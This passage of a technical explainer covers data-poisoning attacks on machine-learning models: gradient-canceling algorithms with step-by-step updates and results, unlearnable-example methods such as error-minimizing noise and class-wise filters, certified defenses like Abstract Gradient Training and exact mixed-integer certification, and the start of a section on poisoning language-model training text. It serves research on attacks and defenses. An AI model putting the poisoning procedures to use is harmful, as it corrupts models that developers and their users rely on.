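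3. Compute g(ν) and the remaining gradient r = g(μ) + ε_d × g(ν).
4. Move each poisoned example z_j to z_j − η × (1/n) × (∇_z∇_w ℓ(z_j; w)) · r, where n is the number of clean examples.
5. Project each example onto the allowed set, for instance by moving any pixel outside the valid range to the nearest valid value. Return to step 3.

The mixed derivative in step 4 measures how the example's gradient changes as its pixels change. Software can compute the product of this derivative and r with about as much computation as an ordinary gradient takes. The method can also change labels, but Lu and colleagues changed only the inputs. They ran 1,000 rounds in each experiment.

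The logistic example from the last section illustrates the process. Every clean point has signed input 1 (the input multiplied by its label), and the target is w = −1. The attacker adds three poisoned points for each clean one, which is above the threshold of 2.63.

| Signed input of the poison | Gradient of each poisoned point | Remaining gradient per clean point |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (copy of a clean point) | −0.731 | −2.92 |
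| 0 | 0 | −0.73 |
| −0.4 | 0.161 | −0.25 |
| −0.77 | 0.244 | 0 |

Gradient descent moves the poison inputs from the values in the first row to those in the last. Their labels never change, but the inputs cross the origin to the side where the clean model would predict the opposite label. An attack that doesn't change labels can therefore still produce examples that look mislabeled.

### How it differs from gradient matching

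Gradient matching minimizes the angle between the poison's gradient and a harmful direction, measured at the surrogate's parameters. Gradient canceling instead minimizes the length of the total gradient at the harmful model, so that training would stay there if it reached that model. If the loss is strictly convex, a zero gradient guarantees that training to convergence ends at the harmful model. A neural network's loss is not convex, so training may end elsewhere.

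To use gradient matching for an indiscriminate attack, the attacker needs a loss that rewards wrong answers, such as −ln(1 − p), where p is the probability the model gives to the correct label. Lu and colleagues point out that the gradients of this reversed loss can differ greatly in size from those of ordinary training, so the attacker can usually match only their direction. In a small regression experiment, gradient matching led to different parameters at each poison ratio, while gradient canceling reached its target parameters at every ratio. At low ratios it did so by placing the poison far from the clean data.

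### The 2023 results

Lu and colleagues tested the attack on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, which contains small photographs in 200 classes. They added the poison to the clean data, trained a model from scratch until it converged, and measured the fall in test accuracy. The attacker knew the clean training data and the architecture. All attacks used the same random seed, so the results don't show how much the damage varies between training runs.

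They mainly compared the attack with their own earlier one, Total Gradient Descent Ascent (TGDA), which has no target model. Lu describes TGDA as a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and the other responds. The attacker adjusts the poison using an implicit derivative, then the model takes a training step, and the two steps repeat.

The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points. The columns for TGDA and gradient matching are for a poison ratio of 3%.

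| Model and data | Target installed directly | τ | Canceling, 3% | Canceling, 100% | Canceling, at τ | TGDA | Matching |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 70.9 | 1.15 | 23.0 | 67.0 | 69.7 | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| Three-layer network, MNIST | 20.0 | 2.48 | 6.1 | 12.1 | 19.1 | 1.5 | 2.8 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 24.8 | 0.98 | 9.6 | 23.8 | 23.8 | 1.1 | 2.0 |
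| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 21.7 | 1.29 | 13.7 | 18.3 | 20.0 | 5.5 | 6.0 |
| ResNet-34, TinyImageNet | 24.8 | 1.08 | 13.2 | 16.1–20.2 | 22.8 | 4.4 | 5.5 |

For ResNet-34, the lower of the two figures in the 100% column is for a ratio of 10%.

At the threshold, gradient canceling lowered accuracy nearly as much as directly giving the model the target parameters. But for four of the five models, this took more poisoned images than clean ones. Similar accuracy also does not prove that training reached the target parameters, since many different networks can be equally inaccurate.

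Gradient canceling does not always find the best poison. Lu and colleagues also gave it a target that TGDA had produced, a logistic model trained on equal numbers of poisoned and clean images. TGDA's poison had lowered accuracy by 9.0 points, but the same amount of poison from gradient canceling lowered it by only 5.5. The two-class formula gives this target a τ of 2.33, more than twice the ratio TGDA had used. If TGDA's model had converged, the formula overstates the poison needed. The proven minimum for ten classes, about 0.6, is consistent with the result.

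### Why a later test found almost no damage

In 2025, Engstrom and colleagues used gradient canceling as a baseline for their metagradient attack. Gradient canceling lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy by less than one point, whereas in 2023 it had lowered accuracy by 13.7 points with only slightly more poison. They attribute the difference to their requirement that every poisoned image have valid pixel values.

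To cancel the clean gradient at a poisoning ratio of 3%, the poison's average gradient must be about 33 times as large as the clean average. Larger pixel values produce larger gradients in a network's first layer, so an attack with no limit on pixel values can achieve part of this increase by making them very large.

Lu and colleagues had measured the effect of such a limit themselves, but only on MNIST. With 3% poison, clipping the pixels to the range of the clean images reduced the damage from 22.8 points to 11.3 for logistic regression, from 6.1 to 3.3 for the three-layer network, and from 9.6 to 5.9 for the convolutional network. At higher ratios, clipping still removed slightly more than half of the damage to logistic regression, even though each poisoned image then needs a much smaller gradient. The need for large gradients at low ratios therefore doesn't fully explain why clipping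 weakens the attack.

The 2023 figure of 13.7 points does not apply to an attacker who has to supply ordinary image files, but it may apply where a training program accepts numbers without checking their range. For valid CIFAR-10 images, the 2025 result is more relevant, but it comes from one test with a different network and a shorter training program. The metagradient attack could also change labels, which gradient canceling did not do in 2023. The MNIST results show that limiting pixels to valid values does not always make gradient canceling harmless.

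### Damage below the threshold

Most of the damage in the table occurred far below τ. On CIFAR-10, a ratio of 3%, about one forty-third of τ, did nearly two-thirds as much damage as the target. This is consistent with the theory, because τ is the threshold only for producing the target exactly.

In the logistic example, suppose the attacker can add only one poisoned point per clean point, below the 2.63 needed for w = −1. Gradient descent on the poisoned inputs then stops at a signed input of −1.28, leaving a gradient of −0.45 at the target. Training on this data ends at w = −0.21 instead, but that still mislabels every clean point. The threshold for targeting this model is only 0.42 poisoned points per clean point.

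An attack can do more damage than its target would. With the halved logistic target from the last section and equal amounts of poisoned and clean data, accuracy fell by 79.6 points, compared with 70.9 points when the target was installed directly.

For the same reason, a high τ for one harmful model does not limit an attacker who isn't aiming for a particular model. The metagradient attack succeeds with any parameters that give a high validation loss. It lowered accuracy by 14 points with 2.5% of the images replaced, while the CIFAR-10 target in the table has a τ of 1.29. To use thresholds to show that damage will stay below some level, a defender would need the lowest τ among all models that do at least that much damage. Lu and colleagues' definition allows a set of targets, but they note that checking a large set may be computationally infeasible.

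They suggest using thresholds to improve attacks that have no target. An attacker could take the model such an attack produces, compute its τ, and use gradient canceling to look for a smaller set of poison with the same effect.

### Attacking a classifier built on a frozen network

When a developer freezes an existing network and trains only a linear last layer on its features, the attacker has to cancel only that layer's gradient.

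Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors*, tested gradient canceling on networks that had learned from unlabelled images. With 3% poison and no limits on the poisoned images, the attack lowered accuracy by 29.5 points when the linear layer was trained on the same dataset as the network, and by 39.4 points when it was trained on a different one. The poisoned images had unusually large pixel values and no recognizable content, so a simple filter could remove them.

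They then added a penalty, ½‖μ′ − ν‖², for moving the poison ν away from the clean images μ′ it started as. The damage fell to 2.5 and 4.4 points. This penalty is stricter than a limit on pixel values, which an image can satisfy without resembling anything.

To recover some of the lost effect, they divided the work into three stages:

1. Use GradPC to find a harmful linear layer.
2. Apply gradient canceling to the features, treating them as if they were the training data.
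3. Find images that look ordinary but produce those features. One way is to train a decoder that turns features back into images. The other is to adjust a real image until its features match.

This approach worked better than optimizing the images directly when the poison had to look normal. It can fail at its last stage, because there may be no normal-looking image with the required features.

### Altering a whole dataset so that nobody can train on it

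People who want to stop others from training models on their published photographs can alter every image slightly before release, making "unlearnable examples". The poisoned share λ is then 1, so there is no clean gradient to cancel. Training stops at a useless model if the altered data have zero gradient there.

Huang, Ma and colleagues introduced a well-known method, error-minimizing noise, in 2021. It alternates between training a surrogate model and adjusting the noise on each image to lower the surrogate's loss on the correct label:

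minimize over θ and δ: average of ℓ(x + δ, y; θ)

Here δ is the noise, which must stay within a small bound. Unlike most poison, this noise lowers the loss. In logistic regression, the length of an example's gradient is 1 − p times the length of its input, where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct label. Noise that raises p from 0.6 to 0.99 makes the gradient about forty times shorter. The model quickly learns to recognize the noise that goes with each label, and the images then produce almost no gradient for learning anything else. New images lack this noise, so the model fails on them.

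The noise works much less well on a frozen network. Lu, Yang and colleagues found classifiers of this kind surprisingly robust to it, probably because the network's features already reflect the content of images and training cannot change them to pick up the noise. *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (2026), a survey of methods for protecting images, lists a later paper, *When Priors Backfire*, on the weakness of unlearnable examples against pretraining.

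### Poisoning with filters

Another way to make a dataset unlearnable is to blur each class of images differently. CUDA (Convolution-based Unlearnable Dataset, unrelated to Nvidia's software) does this with a random filter for each class. Each filter is a small grid of weights, one equal to 1 and the others close to zero. It replaces each pixel with a weighted sum of its neighbours, which shifts the image slightly and blurs it. CUDA needs no surrogate model and calculates no gradients.

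Huang, Styborski and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Imperfect Restoration for Data Availability Attack*, analysed how these filters affect training. They first compared the gradient of the filtered images with that of the originals. The two differ, so a step on filtered images is not the best step for reducing the loss on clean ones. A step in a somewhat different direction can still lower the clean loss, so this difference alone would not make a model fail.

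Their second argument explains more. After a step of training, the network's first layer contains traces of every class's filter. When the network processes an image from one class, the trace of that class's filter lines up with the image, while traces of the other filters usually do not. With the nine-by-nine filters that CUDA uses on ImageNet, any two filters have a 98.8% chance of being misaligned. The network can therefore identify a class by its pattern of shift and blur, without learning what the objects look like.

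Huang and colleagues also proposed a stronger version, Imperfect Restoration Poisoning (IRP). After applying a CUDA filter, the attacker fits a second filter for each class to bring the blurred images as close as possible to the originals. The restored images are sharper but keep a fine pattern specific to their class. The pattern therefore survives even a restoration fitted using the originals, at least when the restoring filter is linear and the same size as the first.

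The next table gives ResNet-18's accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 test images after training on fully poisoned data. Random guessing would get 10%. In self-supervised training, the network first learns from unlabelled images. Compression here means converting images to greyscale and saving them as low-quality JPEGs.

| Training data | Ordinary training | Self-supervised | Adversarial training | Compression |
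| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unaltered | 93.9% | 90.6% | 89.6% | 82.4% |
| Error-minimizing noise | 32.5% | 88.5% | 89.3% | 82.1% |
| CUDA | 21.9% | 66.6% | 48.6% | 21.9% |
| IRP | 10.4% | 43.2% | 32.2% | 29.4% |

Adversarial training or compression almost completely removes the effect of error-minimizing noise, but not that of the filters. On a 100-class part of ImageNet, no training method tested got more than 22.1% accuracy with IRP. The comparison favours the filters because the noise could change each pixel by at most 8, while the filters had no such limit. The tests also didn't include a defender who estimates each class's filter and tries to reverse it.

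All of these methods lose most of their effect when some of the data is clean. When IRP was applied to 80% of CIFAR-10, the model reached 85.7% accuracy, compared with 77.4% for a model trained on the clean 20% alone, so the poisoned images helped. The reachability condition suggests that the methods weaken because the clean images have a large gradient at a useless model, and poison whose own gradient is close to zero cannot cancel it.

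Other unlearnable examples can lower a model's accuracy when they are mixed with clean data. In *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025), a model trained on half of the original dataset reached 91.2% accuracy, but adding unlearnable examples lowered this to 69.7%. A developer who suspects that part of a dataset is unlearnable therefore cannot assume that including it is harmless.

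A model's overall accuracy may not matter to someone who only wants to protect their own pictures. Huang and colleagues cite work on protecting artists' styles that found individuals could still protect their own images when most other artists had not altered theirs.

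## Bounding every model that a limited attacker could cause

A high threshold protects against one harmful model, but an attacker may be satisfied with any of many others. A defender can avoid choosing a target model by starting from the limits on what the attacker can change. If the attacker can change at most n training examples by limited amounts, training can produce only certain models. If the defender finds a region that contains all of these models and shows that every model in it behaves acceptably, this guarantees protection against every attack within those limits, including attacks not yet known.

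### The reachable parameter set of a training run

Write D for the clean dataset and T(D) for the collection of all datasets that the attacker could turn it into. Let M be the training program, with its starting parameters, data order, learning rate and number of steps all fixed. M then gives the same parameters every time it runs on the same data. The reachable parameter set is

R = { M(D′) for every D′ in T(D) }

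The set of models that a limited attacker could cause depends on the path of training, which the zero-gradient definition of reachability ignores. With the ten points at x = 1 and y = 1, an attacker who can move one label by up to 1 can set the average label anywhere from 0.9 to 1.1. The gradient is zero when θ equals the average label, so the poisoning-reachable parameters are those from 0.9 to 1.1. But training that starts at θ = 0 with a learning rate of 0.5 and stops after two steps ends at 0.75 times the average label. The result is between 0.675 and 0.825, which doesn't overlap with the range from 0.9 to 1.1.

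T(D) usually contains infinitely many datasets, so nobody can find R by training on each one. Practical methods enclose R in a larger region that is easier to compute.

### From a bound on parameters to a guarantee on behaviour

Sosnin and colleagues use a box, which has a lower limit θL and an upper limit θU for each parameter. They call these limits valid parameter-space bounds if the box contains every model in R. For any measure of harm J, valid bounds give

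max of J(M(D′)) over D′ in T(D) ≤ max of J(θ) over θ in [θL, θU]

The most harmful dataset produces a model that lies in the box, so the maximum over the box is at least as large as the true worst case. The box may also contain models that no allowed dataset produces, which can make this maximum too large. The method is therefore sound, meaning that any guarantee it gives is true, but not complete, because it can fail to find some true guarantees.

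For example, the method's box for the ten-point run after two steps is [0.625, 0.875]. Suppose a lender uses this model and approves an application with x = 1 if the prediction is above 0.6. Every model in the box predicts a value above 0.6, so no allowed change to the label could have altered the decision. If the cut-off is 0.65 instead, some predictions from the box fall below it, and the method gives no guarantee. But the true set starts at 0.675, so the attacker could not have changed this decision either.

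For a classifier, the defender computes an interval for each class's score over all models in the box. If the predicted class's lowest possible score is above every other class's highest, poisoning cannot change the prediction. Certified accuracy is the share of test examples that the model classifies correctly with this guarantee. For a backdoor, the intervals must also cover every trigger the attacker could add to the input.

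The defender usually checks test examples one at a time. This can overstate the total harm, because the worst model for one example may not be the worst for another, and the attacker can produce only one model.

### Abstract Gradient Training, step by step

The algorithm that computes the box is called Abstract Gradient Training. It runs alongside ordinary training:

1. Set the ordinary parameters θ and both limits, θL and θU, to the starting parameters.
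2. Take the next batch and update θ by an ordinary training step.
3. Consider every average gradient that this batch could produce, over all allowed poisonings of the batch and all parameters in the current box.
4. For each parameter, find a lower limit ΔL and an upper limit ΔU on that average gradient.
5. Update the box by θL ← θL − η × ΔU and θU ← θU − η × ΔL.
6. Return to step 2 until the run ends, then output θ and the box.

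Step 2 produces the model that the developer will use and has no effect on the box. Step 3 covers poison in the current batch directly and poison in earlier batches through the box, since earlier poison can affect the current step only by having changed θ. In step 5, the upper limit on the gradient gives the lower limit on the parameter, and vice versa, because training subtracts the gradient. The first box contains the only possible starting point. If one box contains every possible model, the next one does too, so the final box contains every model that the attacker could cause.

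Most of the work is in step 4, which begins by bounding each example's gradient. The program replaces every number in the network with an interval. To multiply two intervals, it multiplies their endpoints in all four combinations and takes the smallest and largest products as the new endpoints. For example, a weight between −1 and 2 times a signal between 3 and 4 lies between −4 and 8. The program carries these intervals forward through the network to the output and then backward to the gradients, which takes at most about four times as much computation as ordinary training.

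A second method, called CROWN, bounds each layer's output by linear functions of its input instead of constants. Sosnin and colleagues adapted it to weights given as intervals. They found that its bounds were tighter than the first method's for deep networks but sometimes looser for shallow, wide ones, so they compute both bounds and keep the tighter one.

The program then combines the examples. For each example and each parameter, it has an upper limit δU on the gradient if the example is clean and a higher limit δ̃U if the attacker has altered it. For a batch of b examples,

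ΔU = (1/b) × [sum of all δU + sum of the n largest values of (δ̃U − δU)]

The lower limit works the same way in the other direction. The program chooses the n worst examples separately for each parameter, which no real attacker could do. Suppose n = 1, and altering example A could raise only the first parameter's gradient, while altering example B could raise only the second's. A real attacker has to choose between A and B, but the box allows for both changes.

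The budget n also applies to each batch, not to the whole dataset. The guarantee covers an attacker who alters n examples in total, since at worst all of them fall in the same batch. But the box is larger than it needs to be for that attacker, because it allows for n altered examples in every batch.

### The ten points with one movable label

At θ = 0, each clean point has a gradient of −1, and the attacker can change one point's label to move its gradient anywhere from −2 to 0. If all ten points are in one batch, the average gradient lies between −1.1 and −0.9, so the first step gives the box [0.45, 0.55]. This box is exactly the set of values of θ that the attacker can cause after that step.

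In the second step, θ can be anywhere in that box. A clean gradient, θ − 1, lies between −0.55 and −0.45, and the attacker can raise or lower one of the ten by a further 1. The limits are

ΔL = (10 × −0.55 − 1) / 10 = −0.65

ΔU = (10 × −0.45 + 1) / 10 = −0.35

The new box runs from 0.45 + 0.175 = 0.625 to 0.55 + 0.325 = 0.875, while the true set is [0.675, 0.825].

The extra width comes from step 5, which starts at θ = 0.45 but subtracts a gradient calculated at θ = 0.55. No run can have both values at the same step. In real training, a model with a higher θ also has a higher gradient, which moves it back towards the others. Interval arithmetic doesn't track this connection. If the current width is w, the true width after the next step is 0.5w + 0.1, but the interval method gives 1.5w + 0.1.

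| Steps | True reachable set | True width | Computed box | Computed width |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.675 to 0.825 | 0.15 | 0.625 to 0.875 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.79 to 0.96 | 0.18 | 0.64 to 1.11 | 0.48 |
| 5 | 0.87 to 1.07 | 0.19 | 0.31 to 1.63 | 1.32 |
| 10 | 0.90 to 1.10 | 0.20 | −4.67 to 6.67 | 11.33 |

The true width settles at 0.2, while the computed width keeps growing. After ten steps, the box no longer says anything useful.

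More clean data delays this. If the batch holds 1,000 points and the attacker can still move only one label, every width in the table is a hundred times smaller. After ten steps, the computed width is 0.11 and training is nearly finished, with θ at 0.999. Sosnin and colleagues likewise often needed larger batches and fewer passes through the data than usual to get meaningful guarantees.

### When the poison can be anything

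An attacker who can replace an example with arbitrary data can produce a gradient of any size, so the box would have no limits. The training program must therefore clip every entry of every per-example gradient to between −κ and κ. To compute the upper limit, the program then adds the b − n largest clean gradients to n copies of κ and divides by b.

If the attacker can replace one of the ten points and κ = 1, the average gradient in the first step lies between −1 and −0.8, so the box is [0.4, 0.5]. With κ = 0.5, clipping cuts all the clean gradients to −0.5 and the box is [0.2, 0.25]. This halves the attacker's influence, but it also halves how far training has moved. This guarantee applies only to models trained with this clipping, whereas the guarantee against limited changes applies to ordinary training.

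### Results on energy, medical and driving data

Sosnin and colleagues' largest dataset contains about two million records of household electricity use. They trained small networks on it in a single pass, with 10,000 records in each batch, and bounded the average squared error on test data. When they compared network designs, the attacker could change the features of 100 records per batch, 1% of the data, by up to 0.01. The bounds were looser for wider and deeper networks and tighter for larger batches. For a network with 50 hidden units, the bounds were informative even when the attacker could change every record.

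The medical test used retinal scans. The model first learned to tell normal scans from abnormal ones without seeing any that showed drusen, a type of deposit in the eye. The researchers then trained its last layers on batches of 6,000 scans, half of which showed drusen and could be poisoned. The guaranteed accuracy stayed above the original model's until the attacker could mislabel about 600 scans per batch, a fifth of those showing drusen. When the attacker could alter pixels but not labels, the guaranteed accuracy fell to the original model's level at about 500 scans per batch and a perturbation bound of 0.02.

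The same model had little protection against backdoors. Even with no poisoned training data, allowing each pixel of a test image to change by up to 0.009 brought the certified accuracy below 50%. A certificate against backdoors has to cover adversarial examples as well as poison, so it cannot be stronger than the trained model's resistance to altered inputs.

The driving experiment used a network that predicts a steering angle from a camera image. Its last layers were trained on a video with difficult lighting, in batches of 10,000 images, under the assumption that an attacker could change the recorded angles. In one example, the attacker could change 300 angles per batch (3%) by up to 0.01 each. Training on the new video improved the predictions, but the guaranteed limit on the error rose with the number of altered angles. How fast it rose depended strongly on how far each angle could be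 changed.

| Task | Parts trained with bounds | Batch size | Seconds per step, with bounds | Seconds per step, ordinary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Household electricity | Whole network | 10,000 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| Retinal scans | Last layers | 6,000 | 0.96 | 0.10 |
| Steering | Last layers | 10,000 | 53 | 42 |

Sosnin and colleagues say training typically takes less than twice as long as usual, although training on the retinal scans took almost ten times as long. Both slowdowns are manageable. The main obstacle is the wide intervals, which are why two of the three tests trained only the last layers of an existing network.

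The researchers also compared the boxes with the effects of simple attacks. On the electricity data, an attacker who altered the features of 2,000 records per batch moved the parameters only slightly from their clean path, and the boxes were far larger than that shift. Part of the gap may exist because the attacks were not designed to be optimal.

Sosnin and colleagues compared their certificates with others on handwritten digits. They reduced each image to 32 numbers, trained a linear classifier for three steps on all 60,000 images at once, and let the attacker change labels. Their guarantees were better than those of an earlier method for linear models when few labels were changed. Certificates from ensembles trained on separate partitions of the data were stronger at every budget, but they required 3,000 models and about 20 hours of computation, while the box took a few seconds.

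### Deleting data and protecting privacy

The calculation works for any limited change to the training data, whoever makes it. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) applies it to unlearning, in which a developer must remove the influence of certain people's data, and to differential privacy, which limits how much a system's output can reveal about any one person.

Unlearning removes up to n examples. The upper limit on a parameter's average gradient is the average after removing the n examples with the smallest gradients. Removal is the easiest change to bound because every remaining gradient comes from a known example. In a test on artificial data, the bounds for removal were tighter than those for changing features, changing labels or replacing whole examples.

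If a prediction is the same for every model in the resulting box, removing any n of the examples and retraining would not change it. A company could therefore keep answering such queries with its existing model until it has received more than n deletion requests. The deleted data still influences the model, so this is not unlearning in the usual sense.

Differential privacy requires that replacing one person's data change the probability of any output by at most a fixed factor. A system can achieve this by adding random noise to each prediction. Without further information, the noise has to be large enough for the worst case, in which one person's data reverses the answer. The box allows less noise for stable predictions. If replacing up to n′ examples cannot change a yes-or-no prediction, then its smooth sensitivity, the quantity that sets the amount of noise, is at most

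exp(−β × n′)

The constant β can be up to a sixth of the privacy budget, where a smaller budget means stronger privacy. With a budget of 2 and a prediction that 15 replacements cannot change, the smooth sensitivity is at most exp(−5), or about 0.007, compared with a worst-case sensitivity of 1. The worst-case method sets the noise scale to the sensitivity divided by the privacy budget, while the smooth-sensitivity method uses six times the sensitivity divided by the budget. The noise scale therefore falls from 0.5 to about 0.02, a factor of about 25. The smooth-sensitivity method does not reduce the noise near the boundary between the classes, where a single replacement may change the prediction.

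This approach kept accuracy close to that of a noise-free system on artificial data, retinal scans and film reviews, at privacy budgets up to ten times smaller than worst-case noise allowed. The gains were largest when the classes were well separated or the training set was large.

### FullCert and the limits of intervals

*FullCert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2024) develops a similar interval method for a different attacker, who can slightly change every feature of every training example and then change the test input. Because this attacker can alter any number of examples, the method uses the full interval for each one instead of choosing the n worst.

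They also analysed why the intervals grow. Subtracting one interval from another adds their widths, so

width of the new box = width of the old box + η × width of the gradient interval

and the box can never shrink, even when real training brings models together. The situation gets worse once the box contains the point where training should end. The gradient interval then includes both positive and negative values, so a step can push the lower limit down and the upper limit up. In the ten-point example, the lower limit rises to 0.64 after three steps, when the box first contains 1, and has fallen to 0.31 by the fifth.

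Lorenz and colleagues conclude that a training run should have few steps and a small learning rate, but a smaller learning rate can require more steps. In the ten-point example, a single step with a learning rate of 1 takes θ to 1, and the box is exactly the true set, [0.9, 1.1]. With a learning rate of 0.01, θ takes 138 steps to reach 0.75, and by then the box is 0.59 wide.

In their experiments, the attacker's changes had to be very small. On a dataset of points in two interlocking half circles, often called half-moons, a network trained from scratch had a certified accuracy of 75% with changes of up to 0.001 per feature. On handwritten 1s and 7s, where guessing would be right about half the time, certified accuracy was 60% with changes of up to 0.0001. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, 0.0001 is about a fortieth of one brightness level in an ordinary image file, so an attacker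 who had to save the images as such files could not make a change that small.

Certified accuracy was higher when the network had first trained on 100 trusted examples, because it then had less left to learn. Lorenz and colleagues also note that their proofs assume exact arithmetic, while their software rounds numbers, as ordinary programs do. They expect the effect to be negligible, but a strict guarantee would have to account for it.

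### Replacing intervals with optimization

Interval bounds are loose because they don't capture how quantities depend on each other. In *MIBP-Cert*, Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2025) keep these dependencies within each training step by writing the step as a mixed-integer bilinear program. This is an optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers and some constraints multiply two variables. Solving it gives the exact smallest and largest value of each parameter after the step, given the limits on the parameters before it. Lorenz et al. report much higher certified accuracy and more stable training than earlier methods, especially when the attacker can make larger changes.

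The method still passes only limits on the parameters from one step to the next, so it can lose dependencies between steps. Sosnin and colleagues measured the effect in their 2025 paper. They trained a linear classifier with ten parameters on 128 half-moons points for 14 steps and let the attacker flip one label. Because only 128 flips were possible, they could train on every poisoned dataset and find every model the attacker could cause.

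They compared five ways of bounding the parameters. The full program treats the choice of flipped label as a whole-number decision and multiplies variables exactly. The other programs relax one or both of these to make the problem easier. The table gives the width of the box summed over all ten parameters, first when the program handles one step at a time and then when it handles all 14 together.

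| Method | Width, one step at a time | Width, all steps together | Time for all steps together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intervals | 339.7 | – | – |
| Both features relaxed | 311.3 | 207.7 | 2.6 minutes |
| Whole-number decisions relaxed | 296.4 | 201.9 | 9.2 hours |
| Multiplication relaxed | 207.5 | 16.6 | 2.5 hours |
| Full program | 198.5 | 15.3 | 54 minutes |

The intervals took 2.2 seconds to compute, but their box was 22 times as wide as the exact one. For every parameter, actual label flips reached both the lower and upper limits of the exact box.

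The full program still gave a width of 198.5 when it handled each step separately. More than half of the intervals' excess width therefore comes from losing the connections between steps, which no improvement within a step can fix. Requiring whole-number decisions matters almost as much, because a program that lets the attacker flip a label partway, or spread one flip over several examples, gives a width above 200 even when it covers the whole run. Relaxing the multiplication makes the box less than a tenth wider.

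### One program for the whole run

The exact box can still contain models that no attacker can produce, because the flip that maximizes one parameter may not maximize another. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, published in February 2026, avoids the box by putting the attack, the training run and the test of the finished model into a single optimization problem.

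The program contains these parts:

1. A variable for each training example that is 1 if the attacker alters it and 0 if not, with a total of at most n.
2. Variables for the altered features and labels, which must equal the originals wherever the first variable is 0.
3. Constraints that reproduce every training step, including the model's output, the gradient and the new parameters.
4. A variable for each test example that records the finished model's prediction.
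5. An objective to maximize, such as the number of wrong predictions.

Integer variables represent the points where training switches from one rule to another. With the hinge loss, for instance, an example has a nonzero gradient only when it lies inside the margin or on the wrong side of the decision boundary. A binary variable indicates whether the example meets this condition and turns its gradient on or off in the next parameter update.

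The solver works by branch and bound. It splits the problem into cases, such as "example 12 is altered" and "example 12 is not altered", and computes an upper limit on the harm possible in each case. It discards any case whose limit is no higher than the harm of the best attack found so far. It therefore always has a real attack and a limit on the harm that any attack can do. When the attack's harm equals that limit, the attack is provably the worst possible.

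The method is sound because the upper bound is valid even if the solver stops early. It is complete because the constraints describe the training run exactly, so given enough time, the solver will either find an attack that breaks a property or prove that none exists.

The time the solver needs severely restricts the method. The experiments used models with a single linear layer and datasets of 80 to 320 training examples, and allowed one hour for each problem. On a half-moons dataset of 100 points, the solver proved that it had found the worst attack only for budgets of up to five label flips. For larger budgets, it gave a valid bound but not an exact answer.

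For label flips, that is only slightly better than trying every possibility. There are about 3.9 million ways to flip four labels out of 100, and 75 million ways to flip five. The researchers' search program, which quickly retrains the model on many candidate datasets, could check every combination for budgets of up to about four flips. The optimization method has a clearer advantage when the attacker can change features or numerical labels by any amount within a range, because nobody can list all those options.

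In one such case, the attacker could change 50 of 320 labels in a medical regression dataset by up to 0.5 and aimed to keep the training loss high throughout the run. The best attack, which would have been hard to guess, made the loss swing up and down instead of settling.

An attacker who can replace examples with arbitrary data is the hardest to analyse, because every example might take extreme values and the solver's limits become loose. The researchers reduced the problem by calculating gradients for the clean examples and the n possible replacements separately, then letting the program choose which gradients to use. In a test with eight replacements among 80 examples, this and other tightening steps sped up the proof but did little to find stronger attacks. The researchers needed a separate search for good attacks to shorten the total time substantially.

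The existing interval and step-by-step methods gave a certified accuracy of 0% in every setting tested. This comparison shows those methods at their worst, since one poisoned example has a large effect on a small dataset. The exact method cannot yet handle the large batches on which intervals work best, so nobody has measured how loose the intervals are for the electricity or driving models.

### The cost of fixing the random seed

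All these methods fix the starting parameters and the order of the data, which a program normally draws from a random seed. This matters little to a developer who wants to certify one finished model, because the certificate applies to the run that produced it. But a developer who retrains on the same data with a new seed needs to calculate a new certificate, which may give a weaker guarantee because FullCert's results varied with the starting parameters.

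A fixed order also means that each poisoned example takes the same position as the example it replaces. In practice, inserting an extra example can move all the later ones into different batches. The exact formulation assumes this does not happen, so it does not cover an attacker who changes the size of the dataset in an ordinary, shuffled training program.

Interval methods can drop these assumptions, but their bounds become looser. The first box can cover a range of starting parameters, and the program can take the worst examples from the whole dataset instead of the current batch. In the ten-point example, an initial range of width 1 would add 7.6 to the computed width after five steps, although real training would shrink that range to 0.03. Lorenz and colleagues' step-by-step program could loosen the bounds less, but it too would have to allow for every starting point at once.

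When exact certification fixes the seed, the program finds the best attack for someone who knows that seed, which few real attackers do. The result may therefore overstate the danger in the certified run. It also does not bound the harm that the same poison could do under another seed.

The unlearning certificate compares the current model with one retrained from the same seed. If the company retrains with a new seed, a prediction may change even though the deleted data had no influence on it. The choice of seed matters least for private prediction, because a developer who chooses the seed without looking at the data, and sets the noise using the box from that same run, keeps the privacy guarantee whatever the seed is.

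## Gradient-crafted text for language models

The attacks so far mostly alter images or tables of numbers, where a value can change by a small amount. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and learns to predict each token from the ones before it. An attacker can only replace one token with another, not change it slightly in a direction that helps the attack.

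### Why text is harder to optimise than images

A language model converts each token into a list of numbers called its embedding. An attacker can use the derivative of the loss with respect to these numbers to calculate which way an embedding should move, but a small move leads to a point that corresponds to no token. The attacker also cannot try every combination of real tokens, because a vocabulary of 49,136 tokens allows about 10¹²⁰¹ passages of 256 tokens.

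People who try to reconstruct private training data from gradients face the same obstacle. According to *Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training* (2025), adjusting a guess step by step until its gradient matches the observed one works well for images but less well for text.

The problem is worse at the scale of language model training. Even a small language model trains on billions of tokens, so an attacker can practically train far fewer surrogate models than MetaPoison used, and the poison is usually a much smaller share of the data.

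In *Infusion*, Rosser, Kirk and colleagues (2026) used influence functions, which approximate the implicit derivative, to calculate small edits to existing image and text training examples. On CIFAR-10, they found that editing 0.2% of the data could do about as well as inserting openly poisoned examples. But *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) reports that the method changed behaviour reliably only for images, and that its effect on language models faded with longer training.

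### Replacing tokens one at a time

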